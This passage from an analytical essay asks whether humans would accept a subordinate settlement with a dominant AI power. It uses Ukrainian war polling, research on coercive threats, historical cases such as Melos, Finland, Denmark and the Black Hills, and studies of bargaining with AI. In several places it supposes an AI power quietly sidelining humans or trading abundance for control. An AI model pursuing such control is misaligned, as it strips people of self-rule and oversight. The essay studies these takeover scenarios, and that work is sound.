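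Outside pressure may also have hardened opinion. *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the share of people ready to endure as long as necessary in KIIS polling reached 62% in October 2026, after Washington had eased sanctions on Russia and cut intelligence for Ukraine. By early December it was back to 55%, as winter power cuts began and Russian attacks on civilians continued. Most of the people who left that group moved to "don't know".

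If hope does sustain refusal, the Ukrainian public as a whole behaves somewhat as the bargaining model predicts, refusing less when the odds look worse, unlike the front-line fighters Gómez and Atran studied. A population convinced that it could not win might therefore mostly give in, while a committed minority fought on.

### What changes a refusal

KIIS also varied the terms of the Donbas deal in its latest survey. Each respondent heard one of three versions.

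| What Ukraine would get for leaving Donbas | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security guarantees, with no details | 61% | 33% |
| Guarantees only after the withdrawal, and no American troops, air cover or free weapons | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops stationed in Ukraine first, with a duty to repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

Between 320 and 355 people heard each version, so the ten-point gap between the vague offer and the strongest one could almost be chance, but the 24-point gap between the weak and strong guarantees is too large to be chance. About a quarter of Ukrainians therefore seem to base their answer on whether anyone would enforce the deal, which is a commitment problem and not a sacred value. No outside army could guarantee a settlement between humanity and an AI power that had become more powerful than all its rivals, so the weak guarantee is the better comparison.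 Three-quarters of Ukrainians rejected it.

A majority that opposes giving up land can come to accept it if the terms are generous. *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (bne IntelliNews, March 2026) reported a KIIS poll in which 61% backed a deal that gave up land but included EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction. Incentives had backfired among Israeli and Palestinian absolutists, but the Ukrainian public as a whole became more favourable. This may be because absolutists are a minority of Ukrainians, or because EU membership and security guarantees protect Ukraine's independence, so that people were giving up one thing they held dear to secure another. An AI power offering wealth in return for control would be asking people to give up independence itself.

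Polls by different firms also disagree. In autumn 2026, KIIS found 61% against leaving Donbas. In the same season, Active Group found that 51.7% would allow a territorial compromise to end the war, according to The Moscow Times' *Половина украинцев заявила социологам о готовности уступить территории ради мира* (2026), though nearly half of that group answered only "rather yes". People asked about compromise in general can imagine a tolerable one, whereas KIIS named the cities. Polls today on whether people would accept AI rule would have the same problem, because each respondent would imagine different terms.

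Answers vary even more when questions are open-ended. When Hale and colleagues asked what victory would mean, about a third of respondents gave no clear answer and another third mentioned territory. Of those who mentioned territory, 80% wanted Ukraine to regain all of it, back to the 1991 borders. Of the whole sample, 21% did not mention territory and said an end to the fighting and dying would be victory enough. Only three people mentioned giving up the rest of Donbas as a way for Ukraine to win.

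### Land and self-rule

Ukrainians became more willing to accept the loss of land but continued to reject a Russian-controlled government. In conjoint experiments, the penalty for losing Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk shrank by two-fifths between 2022 and the winter of 2024–25, from 20 points to 12, while the penalty for a Russian-controlled government shrank by about a seventh. Resistance to neutrality also weakened, although neutrality limits a country's sovereignty. KIIS's original question can't be used to compare attitudes to land and independence, because respondents are asked about losing land as a way of keeping independence. Pollsters have run no comparable series on accepting a Russian-controlled government.

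If this carries over, people might gradually become willing to give up territory, resources or even some freedom of action to an AI power, such as the right to build rival AI systems. They would be much slower to let it have the final say. Many Ukrainians treated self-rule as a sacred value, refusing to let deaths count against it. This is good evidence that a mass public, and not just a devoted minority, can hold self-rule sacred in wartime, though it comes from three years of a war that most Ukrainians expected to win.

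The polls probably make Ukrainians look firmer than they are. KIIS does not survey people who left the country after the invasion or who live under occupation. According to a piece on Russia Matters, a Harvard-run website on Russian affairs, many sceptics about resistance were among those who left. People also hesitate to sound unpatriotic during a war. *A grim reality and a brighter future*, from the Polish research institute OSW, describes a KIIS test in which trust in Zelensky was 61% when people spoke for themselves but 53% when they reported an acquaintance's opinion. Dill and colleagues reduced this problem by letting people answer privately on a tablet. But telephone polls also miss soldiers at the front, many of whom oppose concessions. Humans who wanted no part in a war with AI could not leave as some Ukrainians did, so their opinions would still count.

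These surveys also measured attitudes toward one particular enemy. Ukrainians have lived under rule from Moscow and know what has happened in the occupied towns, so those who reject a Russian-controlled government may be refusing repression more than foreign rule as such. The conjoint experiment cannot separate the two. Ethnic Russians in Ukraine objected much less to such a government, even when they lived in the same places as ethnic Ukrainians, so it clearly matters who the ruler is. An AI power would be alien to everyone, but it might have no record of either cruelty or keeping its word. Other countries could then judge it by how it treated the first country to accept its rule.

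## What weaker peoples did when offered a subordinate peace

A Ukrainian who rejects a Russian-controlled government in a survey faces no consequences for the answer. Weaker states and conquered peoples have actually had to accept or refuse such offers, and some left records of what they decided and why. Political scientists have also counted how often states give in to threats, and those counts are a safer starting point than the famous cases.

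### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 compellent threats, in which one state openly demanded that another make a material change, such as giving something up or changing its behaviour, and threatened to use force if it did not. The target did essentially everything the threatening state wanted in 87 cases (41%). In the rest, it refused or conceded only part.

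| Who made the threat, and how | Number of threats | Target fully complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state with higher military spending than its target | 163 | 36% |
| A state with lower military spending than its target | 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 33 | 18% |
| Any other pairing | 177 | 46% |
| With troop movements or another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 13% |

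So the stronger states got their way less often. The United States has a similar record when it threatens other countries. The political scientist Matthew Cebul cites a 2003 review of 15 prominent cases, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes.

*Goliath's Curse* (2010), also by Sechser, explains refusal without appealing to sacred values. A state that gives in once may look like an easy target, so it loses more by conceding than the thing it hands over. The stronger state could make up for this by asking for less or adding a side payment. But Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much their targets care about looking weak, and so offer too little.

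Sechser models this in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* with two rounds of demands. Suppose the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning a war over some good. It doesn't know whether its target is determined, and would count the harm of fighting as equal to 5% of the good, or irresolute, and would count it as 20%. If there could be only one demand, the determined target would give up as much as 75% of the good to avoid war, and the irresolute one 90%. But if both sides expect a later dispute, which they value at 80% of the first, the irresolute target will refuse any first demand above 78%, because refusing makes it look determined and so leads to a smaller second demand.

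The stronger side can safely ask for 75% of the good, which both kinds of target will accept. Or it can ask for 78%, which only the irresolute target will accept, and learn from the answer how much to demand later. If war would do it damage worth 10% of the good, the higher demand is worth the risk whenever it thinks the target is more likely to be irresolute than determined. If war would do it no damage, it will take the risk even when it puts the chance of a determined target at almost three in four. Stronger states suffer less from war, so they take more risks and meet more refusals.

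An AI power whose abilities grew every year would have many chances to make further demands, so the value of a reputation for toughness would give humans a reason to refuse even a modest first demand. But that reputation would help only if they could refuse again. In Sechser's model, the target's odds are as good in the second dispute as in the first, whereas humans who had fought a vastly stronger AI and lost might have nothing left to bargain with. A reputation would also be of little use after a settlement that handed over the final say all at once, since little would be left to protect.

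Some refusals may instead come from a commitment problem, in which the weaker side doubts that the stronger side will keep its promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, which Cebul co-wrote, argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and that powerful states therefore need a record of restraint. An AI power making its first offer would have no such record.

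The figures are open to doubt. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, objected that they seem to make military weakness an asset in coercion, contrary to what scholars had believed. This is probably partly because Sechser counted only explicit demands. A government that knows it would lose may give its powerful neighbour what it wants before anyone threatens it, and his list leaves out such concessions. Sechser thinks this is a minor problem, because it is hard to hint at a demand for something specific. He also included threats by leaders who may have planned to attack whatever the answer, so some of the targets may have had no real chance of peace.

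Most of the demands were also smaller than subordination. Of the 210 threats, 123 involved territory, 99 involved a change of policy, and only 23 involved who should govern. The refusal rate across all the threats is therefore a poor estimate of how often people refuse foreign rule.

### Consent and compliance

The sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people can come to accept outsiders as legitimate rulers to the extent that the outsiders govern effectively and fairly. For Hechter, rule is effective when the economy grows and people get plenty of the public goods that suit their culture, and fair when rulers follow just procedures. In one of his cases, the leading families of the medieval Republic of Genoa feuded so badly that the city hired its chief magistrate from elsewhere, because an outsider belonged to none of them.

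An AI power might do well on both counts, since it could make people rich, provide excellent hospitals and apply the same rules to everyone. People generally assume that foreign rulers lack legitimacy, but little evidence supports the assumption, according to *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, including Hechter, 2016). The Genoese, however, chose their outsider, gave him a fixed term and could replace him. They delegated government but kept the final say, which humans would lose in a subordinate settlement. If Hechter is right, the quality of the government matters more than who runs it, and many people might come to accept AI rule some years after refusing it in a vote.

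Rulers can also manage without consent. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied industrial societies under occupation, including Belgium and northern France in the First World War, nearly all of German-occupied Europe in the Second, the Japanese empire and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and force a defeated society to collaborate politically and economically. He argues that modern economies are easier to exploit because they give occupiers better tools of control and people stronger reasons to keep working, whereas many scholars had expected nationalism to turn such places into quagmires. Resistance movements existed nearly everywhere, but they seldom stopped the occupier from profiting.

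In his sceptical review *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asked whether conquest was profitable in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Those are fair counterexamples, though none was a rich industrial economy. People whose food, wages and electricity depended on systems run by an AI power would be more like the wartime Belgians, but even more dependent.

The occupied populations Liberman studied mostly kept working, but this is weak evidence of what they held sacred, because someone can believe that national independence should never be traded away and still go to work.

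### Melos

The best-known refusal of a subordinate peace took place in 416 BC, when Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos. Melos was a Spartan colony that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. According to the historian Thucydides, the Melians could keep their land if they became allies of Athens and paid tribute. They offered friendship and neutrality instead, and Athens besieged the city. It surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent their own settlers. INSS's *From Soft Power to Hard Power*, a study of Finnish security policy, uses Melos as a warning that weak states cannot take their survival for granted.

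The Melians in Thucydides talk like people with a sacred value. They refuse to give up in a moment the freedom of a city that has stood for 700 years, and they say it would be cowardly for people who are still free not to try everything before submitting. The second remark comes close to describing the value of resisting in the bargaining model.

But they also think they might win. They expect the gods to favour a just cause, and they expect Sparta to help its own colony, if only out of shame. The Athenians spend much of the conversation telling them that no one will come. Melos had also held out against an Athenian raid ten years earlier, so its leaders had some reason to think they could do it again. Distrust of the offer plays a smaller part, since Athens did rule most of its empire by taking tribute and leaving cities in place.

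Thucydides was not at the talks and composed the speeches himself, so we can't know how far the Melians believed the arguments he gives them. The island's rulers and its people may also have disagreed about what terms to accept. The rulers would not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people, and the envoys accused them of fearing that the people would be persuaded.

### Finland

In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted a deeper defensive zone around Leningrad. According to Sechser, he demanded at various points a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage in Finnish ports and several islands. He offered compensation, including a larger but poorer stretch of Soviet land further north. The Finns made counteroffers. At one point the Soviet negotiators pointed at the map and asked repeatedly whether Finland would "perhaps give up this island". The talks failed, and the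 Soviet Union invaded on 30 November.

Finland fought for just over three months and then gave up about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had first asked for. The war killed around 25,000 Finns and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

Sacred values explain rather little of the original refusal. The Finnish government was willing to give up some territory and haggled over how much. Marshal Mannerheim, who commanded the army, and Juho Kusti Paasikivi, who led the talks in Moscow, both favoured larger concessions. Distrust explains more. The new border would have deprived Finland of fortifications it would need if Stalin made another demand. Some ministers also thought he was bluffing, and many Finns hoped for help from Sweden or the Western powers.

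What happened to Finland's neighbours suggests that the distrust was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received Soviet threats in the same months and accepted limited settlements that let in Soviet bases. The Soviet Union annexed all three within a year, in the summer of 1940. The Finns could not have known this when they refused, and Stalin might have treated Finland differently.

When the fighting began, Stalin set up a rival Finnish government of communists living in the Soviet Union, which turned a dispute about land into one about self-rule. Finns who had fought each other in a civil war in 1918 now fought on the same side. When Stalin dropped his puppet government and Finland's hopes of outside help faded, the Finns accepted harsh territorial terms. They were more willing to give up land than the right to govern themselves, as the Ukrainians have been.

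Finland fought the Soviet Union again from 1941 to 1944, alongside Germany, and lost again. Afterwards it kept its elections and its economy but took care not to antagonize Moscow in foreign policy. Finland may have won this mild form of subordinate peace partly by fighting. The historian Kimmo Rentola argues that good relations after 1945 rested largely on how well the Finns had fought, according to History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review*.

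Even without a sacred value at stake, a weaker side can have reason to resist, because a hard fight can improve the terms if it does the stronger side real damage. In the bargaining model, Stalin learned from the war with Finland that occupying the whole country would bring heavier losses than he had thought. An AI power with reliable forecasts and a 99% chance of victory would have less to learn from a fight.

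### Denmark

Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940. Its envoy told the Danes that Germany would respect their independence if they did not resist, and the government gave in within hours, after brief fighting. The king, the parliament, the courts and the police stayed in place. In March 1943 the Danes held a fairly free election, although the government had banned the Communists. The established parties, which had cooperated with the occupier, won more than 90% of the vote, and the Danish Nazis won about 2%.

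Denmark and Norway received similar German ultimatums on the same morning. Denmark accepted and Norway refused, and differences in their odds explain this better than differences in values do. The two countries had much the same institutions and political culture, but Denmark is flat, small and attached to Germany by land, while Norway had mountains, distance and a realistic hope of British help. Norway fought for two months, and its government then went into exile in London. There is therefore little reason to conclude that Danes cared less than Finns about running their own country.

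The Danish settlement lasted a little over three years. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused. German forces imposed martial law, the Danish navy sank many of its own ships to keep them out of German hands, and the government stopped functioning, although civil servants kept the country running. A few weeks later, Danes helped more than 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden by boat.

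Perhaps the Germans had made a demand that no Danish government could accept. But by August 1943 Germany had also lost at Stalingrad and in North Africa, so resistance looked much less futile than it had in 1940. The harsher demand and the better odds came together, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, the Danes had accepted a set of terms, not whatever the occupier might demand next. An AI power could face the same problem with humans who had lived quietly under its rule for years.

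### Refusing the money for the Black Hills

The Black Hills of South Dakota and Wyoming are sacred to the Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux. An 1868 treaty with the United States guaranteed the Sioux "undisturbed use and occupation" of the area. In 1877, a year after Sioux and allied warriors defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn, the United States took the hills and their gold without the consent the treaty required. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the taking was wrongful and upheld an award of compensation, but the Sioux have never collected it (PBS NewsHour, *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion*, 2011).

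The court valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877 and added $88 million in interest, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. The total is about $105 million, though some accounts put it at $102 million. The government has held the money in a trust fund since the award.

Its present value is uncertain because the balance has never been public. Estimates in August 2011 ranged from $650 million, a figure from court papers, to the $1.3 billion in the PBS headline. Nauman (2025) reports speculation that the interest alone exceeds $1 billion, and Teaching American History puts the total above $2 billion. People outside the tribes and the government can't estimate it more precisely than between $1 billion and slightly over $2 billion.

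The tribes that refuse this money are among the poorest communities in the United States. When PBS NewsHour visited the Pine Ridge reservation in 2011, unemployment was above 80%. Leaders gave several reasons for refusing:

- the hills are the spiritual centre of the Sioux nation and were never for sale;
- taking the money would amount to selling them;
- the federal government might then consider its treaty obligations settled;
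- the sum was a fraction of the gold, timber and minerals taken from the land, and individual members would spend their share within weeks.

The first two reasons are statements of a sacred value, the third is distrust, and the last is an objection to the terms. Leaders who give all four may not know which would still matter if the others went away.

Davies (2019), a columnist who belongs to the Oglala Lakota tribe, gives a rival account that makes the refusal look less principled. He writes in *There's more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye* that all the tribes wanted the money in 1980 and had hired their lawyers to get money, not land. By his account, a young Oglala lawyer named Mario Gonzalez persuaded his own tribe to let him seek an injunction, which stopped the payment and kept open the possibility of getting the land back. Davies says everyone came to remember having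 refused only later. But Gonzalez told PBS NewsHour that the tribes had demanded land since 1877.

Nauman also credits Gonzalez with stopping the payment, so the legal part of the story looks solid. If Davies is right about the rest, a tactical decision by a few people became, within a generation, a position that tribal politicians could not abandon. Goddard thinks land comes to look indivisible in this way. The belief may be just as sincere now, even though it began as a tactic.

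Not every member agrees with the refusal. In 2009, 19 people from eight Sioux tribes sued to make the government pay the money out to individuals. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) reports that the Rosebud Sioux Tribe intervened against them, arguing that accepting the money would jeopardise the return of the land, and that a federal judge dismissed the case in 2011. The money belongs to the tribes, so individual members cannot claim it. According to Nauman, Oglala officials opposed a journalist's request for the fund's balance in 2025, partly because publishing it would help people press the tribes to distribute the money. This suggests the officials expected some members to want it.

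The leaders' demands are also more modest than "never for sale" sounds. In 2011 they wanted unused federal land back, together with joint management or rent, and they left out Mount Rushmore, private homes and the local air base. One member, Edward Charging Elk, proposed that the government return 1.3 million acres, relabel the trust fund as back rent and pay about $7 million a year from then on. The Sioux would then accept the money they had refused, but as rent rather than as the price of the land. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that renaming a forbidden trade can make it more acceptable, though Charging Elk's proposal would return land as well as rename the payment.

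The campaign has continued through ordinary politics. In June 2026 all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation for the return of federal land in the hills (Perez 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). The same month, the Forest Service signed an agreement with the tribes on the care of the Black Elk Wilderness (Keres 2026, *Caring for the heart of everything that is*). That August, Native organisations and tribes won a temporary court order against exploratory drilling, and the company withdrew its plan (First Nations 2026, *Protecting the Black Hills and Pe’Sla*). A Lakota youth charity has also bought a tract of land beside Bear Butte, another sacred site (Fortune 2024).

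Nobody has taken up arms over the money since the award, although armed activists had occupied the village of Wounded Knee on Pine Ridge for 71 days in 1973. The most likely reason the Lakota haven't fought is that war would be hopeless, while lawsuits and lobbying sometimes work. Refusing also does little harm to either side. The Lakota go without the money, but nobody punishes them for it and the fund keeps growing while they wait for a better offer. The United States keeps the hills whether or not they sign.

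So a people can reject a settlement for 46 years and call the thing at stake sacred, yet not use violence against the stronger side that holds it. But the timing of the offer matters. The Lakota fought when the United States was trying to take the land, and were offered money a century after they had lost it. If humans received an offer before they lost control, they would be closer to the Melians or the Finns. If they received it after being quietly sidelined, they would be closer to the Lakota, and might refuse to sign anything while the AI power carried on as before.

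### The missing submissions

Four cases are too few to estimate how often weaker peoples refuse, and these four are not a fair sample. Melos is famous because Thucydides wrote about it. Athens was collecting tribute from well over a hundred other cities at the time, but no dialogue survives in which their leaders decided to pay. Many other Native American tribes accepted compensation for lost land, and few outsiders have heard of their cases because the disputes ended when they took the money. A good estimate would require a list of every subordinate peace ever offered, including those accepted so readily that no one threatened force. Nobody has such a list, but refusals would probably make up a smaller share of it than they do of the cases in history books or in Sechser's data.

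Perhaps a more important difference from the AI case is that nearly all human conquerors wanted something that only living people could supply. The Athenians told the Melians that both sides would gain if Melos submitted, because Athens preferred tribute to a ruin. Germany wanted Danish butter and bacon, so it had a reason to keep Denmark calm and its terms lenient. The occupiers Liberman studied profited because millions of people went to work. Conquerors' need for living people gave the weaker side some protection after it submitted, and people could count on that protection when deciding whether to submit.

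The Black Hills are the exception. The United States wanted land and gold there and had little use for Lakota labour. It took the hills the year after a military defeat, paid nothing for them for a century, and kept them even after its Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. An AI power that ran its own factories would have just as little use for human labour. The Lakota could at least lobby the Congress of the country that had taken the land, and its courts could rule against the government.

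## How people respond to offers and rule by AI

In all of these cases the stronger side was human. People might take an offer from an AI less personally, or they might find obeying a machine more degrading than obeying a foreigner. No AI has made such an offer, but researchers have studied how people bargain with machines over small sums, and pollsters have asked how much power people would let AI have.

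### Unfair offers from a machine

Most of the bargaining experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below 40% of the total. A responder who turns down 10 cents out of a dollar gives up 10 cents to stop the other player from getting 90, which is a small example of the value of resisting.

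Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they received offers to split $10, some apparently from people and some from a computer. Participants refused offers of $1 or $2 more often when they thought a person had made them. Low offers from a person also produced more activity in the anterior insula, an area that researchers associate with disgust and anger. The idea that people reject low offers more often from humans than from computers became the textbook view. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) even states that the usual pattern of refusals appears only when people believe they face a human.

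Experiments with newer AI systems don't support anything so definite. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza's 2026 study, *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, did find the gap seen in older experiments. People accepted 10 cents out of a dollar 49.2% of the time when they thought the offer came from an AI and 37.5% of the time when they thought it came from a human. The researchers' explanation is that people see AI as purely rational. In a separate study, participants rated decision-makers on a 9-point scale from feeling to reason, giving AI 8.35 and a typical human 4.33. People who believed they were dealing with a rational machine seem to have become more calculating themselves. Even so, about half of them refused its offer.

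Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found no such gap among responders. Their participants bargained over 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with another person or an agent built on a GPT language model. The first player made an offer, the second could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each refusal reduced what the players would receive. Over ten rounds, people were about as willing to accept unfair offers from the agent as from a person, though they offered the agent less when proposing. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, had earlier compared human opponents with algorithms that imitated people, maximised their own gains or were left unexplained. Participants generally treated them all alike.

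*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes two studies that found the reverse of Sanfey's result. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that people demand more from a language model than from a human, and Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people refuse disadvantageous offers more often when they come from an AI. The Borthakur experiment repeated the game, which may be part of the reason, since refusing a bad offer can teach the other side to make a better one. In other experiments, people who knew that their choices would train an AI gave up money to teach it to be fair. Sechser's weak states refuse a first demand for much the same reason. It's also possible that people who talk to chatbots every day now see a machine's low offer as intentional, which would have seemed odd in 2003.

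So an AI power could not rely on people to accept an insulting offer just because no human made it. But it might have an advantage if people believe that AI reasons better than they do, because they may then also believe its forecast of who would win a war. That would narrow the difference in expectations that worried Dai. Fu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Shen and Jin in which consumers haggled less with algorithms because they thought the algorithms' offers were better informed. That result, about the price of a used camera, may not carry over to a war forecast from the party that wants humans to surrender.

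It also matters who gets the machine's share. In a third version of the Osaka experiment, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. Responders then became significantly more willing to accept its unfair offers, and the two sides agreed earlier. People apparently refused partly because giving in to the machine benefited nobody. By this reasoning, people would be more likely to refuse a settlement that enriched only AI systems. However, the beneficiary in the experiment was a fellow participant, and people might respond differently if it were a billionaire who owned the AI.

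Niszczota and Antoniou asked what people consider acceptable, rather than what they would do. They paid participants to guess the most common opinion in the group, which discourages people from giving their own. In September 2025, 1,153 Britons judged 11 ways in which one person, or a language model acting for that person, might divide £10 with a stranger who had no say. Participants rated an even split most appropriate in both cases, but they rated eight of the 11 divisions less appropriate when the model made them. The following month, 1,505 Americans judged whether it was appropriate to refuse various offers. They found refusing a low offer equally acceptable whether it came from a model or a human, but refusing a generous one, of 6 or more out of 10, more acceptable if it came from a model.

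People may therefore feel freer to refuse a generous offer from an AI than from a person, but they may not actually refuse more often. In Borthakur's game, people refused advantageous offers from the AI less often than those from humans.

Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders in bargaining experiments chose a human opponent over an AI even when this cost them money. Yet in experiments that PsyPost (2026) reports, participants who could let an AI decide for them did so about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player would not find out. If people object to bargaining with other people's AI but secretly use their own, it would be easier for AI to sideline humans quietly than to reach an open settlement with them.

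All of these games involved small sums, and nobody had to obey the machine afterwards. They measure pride and fairness, which would certainly affect how people responded to an AI's terms, but they provide little evidence about self-rule.

### Work that people refuse to hand over

Studies of which jobs people would give to AI come somewhat closer. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to distinguish people who think AI isn't good enough from people who object to it on principle. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was, then an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the abstract, gives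 a total of 23,570 ratings, or ten occupations per person.

People supported automating 30% of occupations, and 58% when the AI was better and cheaper. They still resisted automating most of the rest, but had strong moral objections to automating only about 12% of occupations, according to Allwork.Space (2026). These included clergy, childcare workers, therapists, artists and funeral staff. A better machine made no difference for these jobs, as we would expect if people were defending a protected value.

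The list of occupations is short, and they have care, ritual and human presence in common more than power. People also judged one occupation at a time. Someone could approve of an AI transport planner, an AI economist and an AI tax inspector, each for good reasons, without having agreed to let AI run the country. If Friis and Riley are right that most resistance disappears once the machines improve, people's principles would not stop AI from quietly sidelining them until the process had gone a long way.

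In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, De Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues tested more directly whether people would refuse AI whatever its benefits. They asked about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if the AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the abstract reports this result for art, companionship and legal AI, so it evidently did not hold for chatbots. Inzlicht explains in the newsletter Speak and Regret that they asked people whether they would keep their view however much good the AI did and however little harm. This is nearly the standard test for a protected value.

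Opposition to one use also predicted opposition to the others, as if people held one general moral attitude to AI. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary posted on Marginal Revolution, reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, in some cases more than a year and a half after answering. This is a correlation, and avoiding a chatbot takes much less sacrifice than fighting an AI. Still, it's better evidence than a survey answer alone, and it indicates that people who refuse AI on moral grounds at present do so by abstaining.

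### Polls on superintelligence

Most polls can't show whether people who dislike advanced AI would refuse it whatever they were offered. A poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, comes closer than most. It accompanied the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories ranged from Meghan Markle to Steve Bannon. The statement, as quoted in Transformer, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Because the ban would end once those two conditions were met, it does not express a sacred value, though some signatories may privately hold one.

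For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm first told them that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at almost every mental task, including "strategic planning that can anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". Thirty percent said it should never be developed, 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe, and 16% would let companies proceed as usual or faster. For AI at the level of human experts, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% chose "never" and 40% chose "only once safe".

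The 30% who rejected superhuman AI even when the alternative included proof of safety are the most likely to refuse any offer. But the question did not mention any benefit large enough to tempt them, and some of them may not believe such proofs. They were also opposing the creation of superhuman AI, and people who want to prevent it might still come to terms with one that already existed.

Bryson Gillette also showed people reasons for and against building superhuman AI and asked them how good each one was. The firm had sorted respondents by how well they knew what AI could already do.

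| Percentage calling this a good reason | All | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against: it would replace human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Against: it could cause human extinction | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| For: it would create abundance and end scarcity | 66% | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| For: it would end disease, ageing and death | 58% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

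As many people objected to losing human decision-making as to extinction, and about as many were attracted by abundance. A subordinate settlement would present roughly this choice between control and abundance, but people judged each reason separately and didn't have to give up abundance to keep control.

The answers are also noisy. About 23% of respondents called human extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. A few may really think so, but many probably meant that extinction would be bad. The descriptions may also have influenced people, because they mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks", though they also mentioned supporters' promises of enormous benefits.

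By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator had written rules for it, and to ban superintelligence permanently. The polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill, according to Common Dreams. The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and the question offered no middle option of waiting until the technology was safe. Many who would have chosen that option apparently preferred a ban to nothing, so the result doesn't show that the share of people who say "never" more than doubled in a year.

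Quinnipiac University (2026) found in a March poll that most Americans wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Adding a human reader need not make the results worse, so respondents were giving up little or nothing. The poll's commentator attributed their answer to distrust, which might decline if AI built a good record.

### AI in government, with rights or on land

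Politicians are an exception to the general preference for humans. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which a majority of Europeans, and 60% of those aged 25 to 34, favoured replacing national parliamentarians with algorithms. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the answers may have reflected dissatisfaction with parliamentarians more than trust in algorithms. Respondents probably also assumed that they could vote the algorithms out again. If so, they had in mind something like the magistrates medieval Genoa hired to govern it.

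In the American poll, two-thirds of people saw a reason to stop AI from replacing "human decision-making", whereas a majority in the other survey liked the idea of AI replacing members of parliament. The surveys differ in country, year and wording, so they can't show that people hold both views at once, though someone easily could. An AI power that described its rule as an end to corrupt politicians might find more support than one that asked humanity to give up control.

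Pollsters have asked much less about what AI systems themselves should have. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that there was something it was like to be that model. Among 178 AI researchers given no further information, 54% supported the project and 20% opposed it. Support was 22% among the 179 told there were no safeguards, and 56% among those told there were. Most researchers, then, did not object in principle to creating a new kind of mind, but the experiment did not cover whether such a mind should own property, vote or govern itself.

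No pollster seems to have asked whether AI systems should hold land. The closest evidence is on opposition to data centres. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building one in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Seventy-seven percent worried about their electricity bills, an ordinary objection that a cheap power contract could presumably meet. People might object on other grounds if AI systems rather than companies owned the buildings.

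### Extinction and successors

People offered a subordinate settlement would have to weigh control against survival, so it matters what they think is bad about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone agrees that this order runs from best to worst. The researchers asked which difference was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% and everybody dying.

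Only about a quarter of participants thought that going from 80% of people dead to extinction, which would also end the human future, was worse than the first 80% of deaths. The share was about half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about three-quarters when participants read that survivors would go on to build a far better world.

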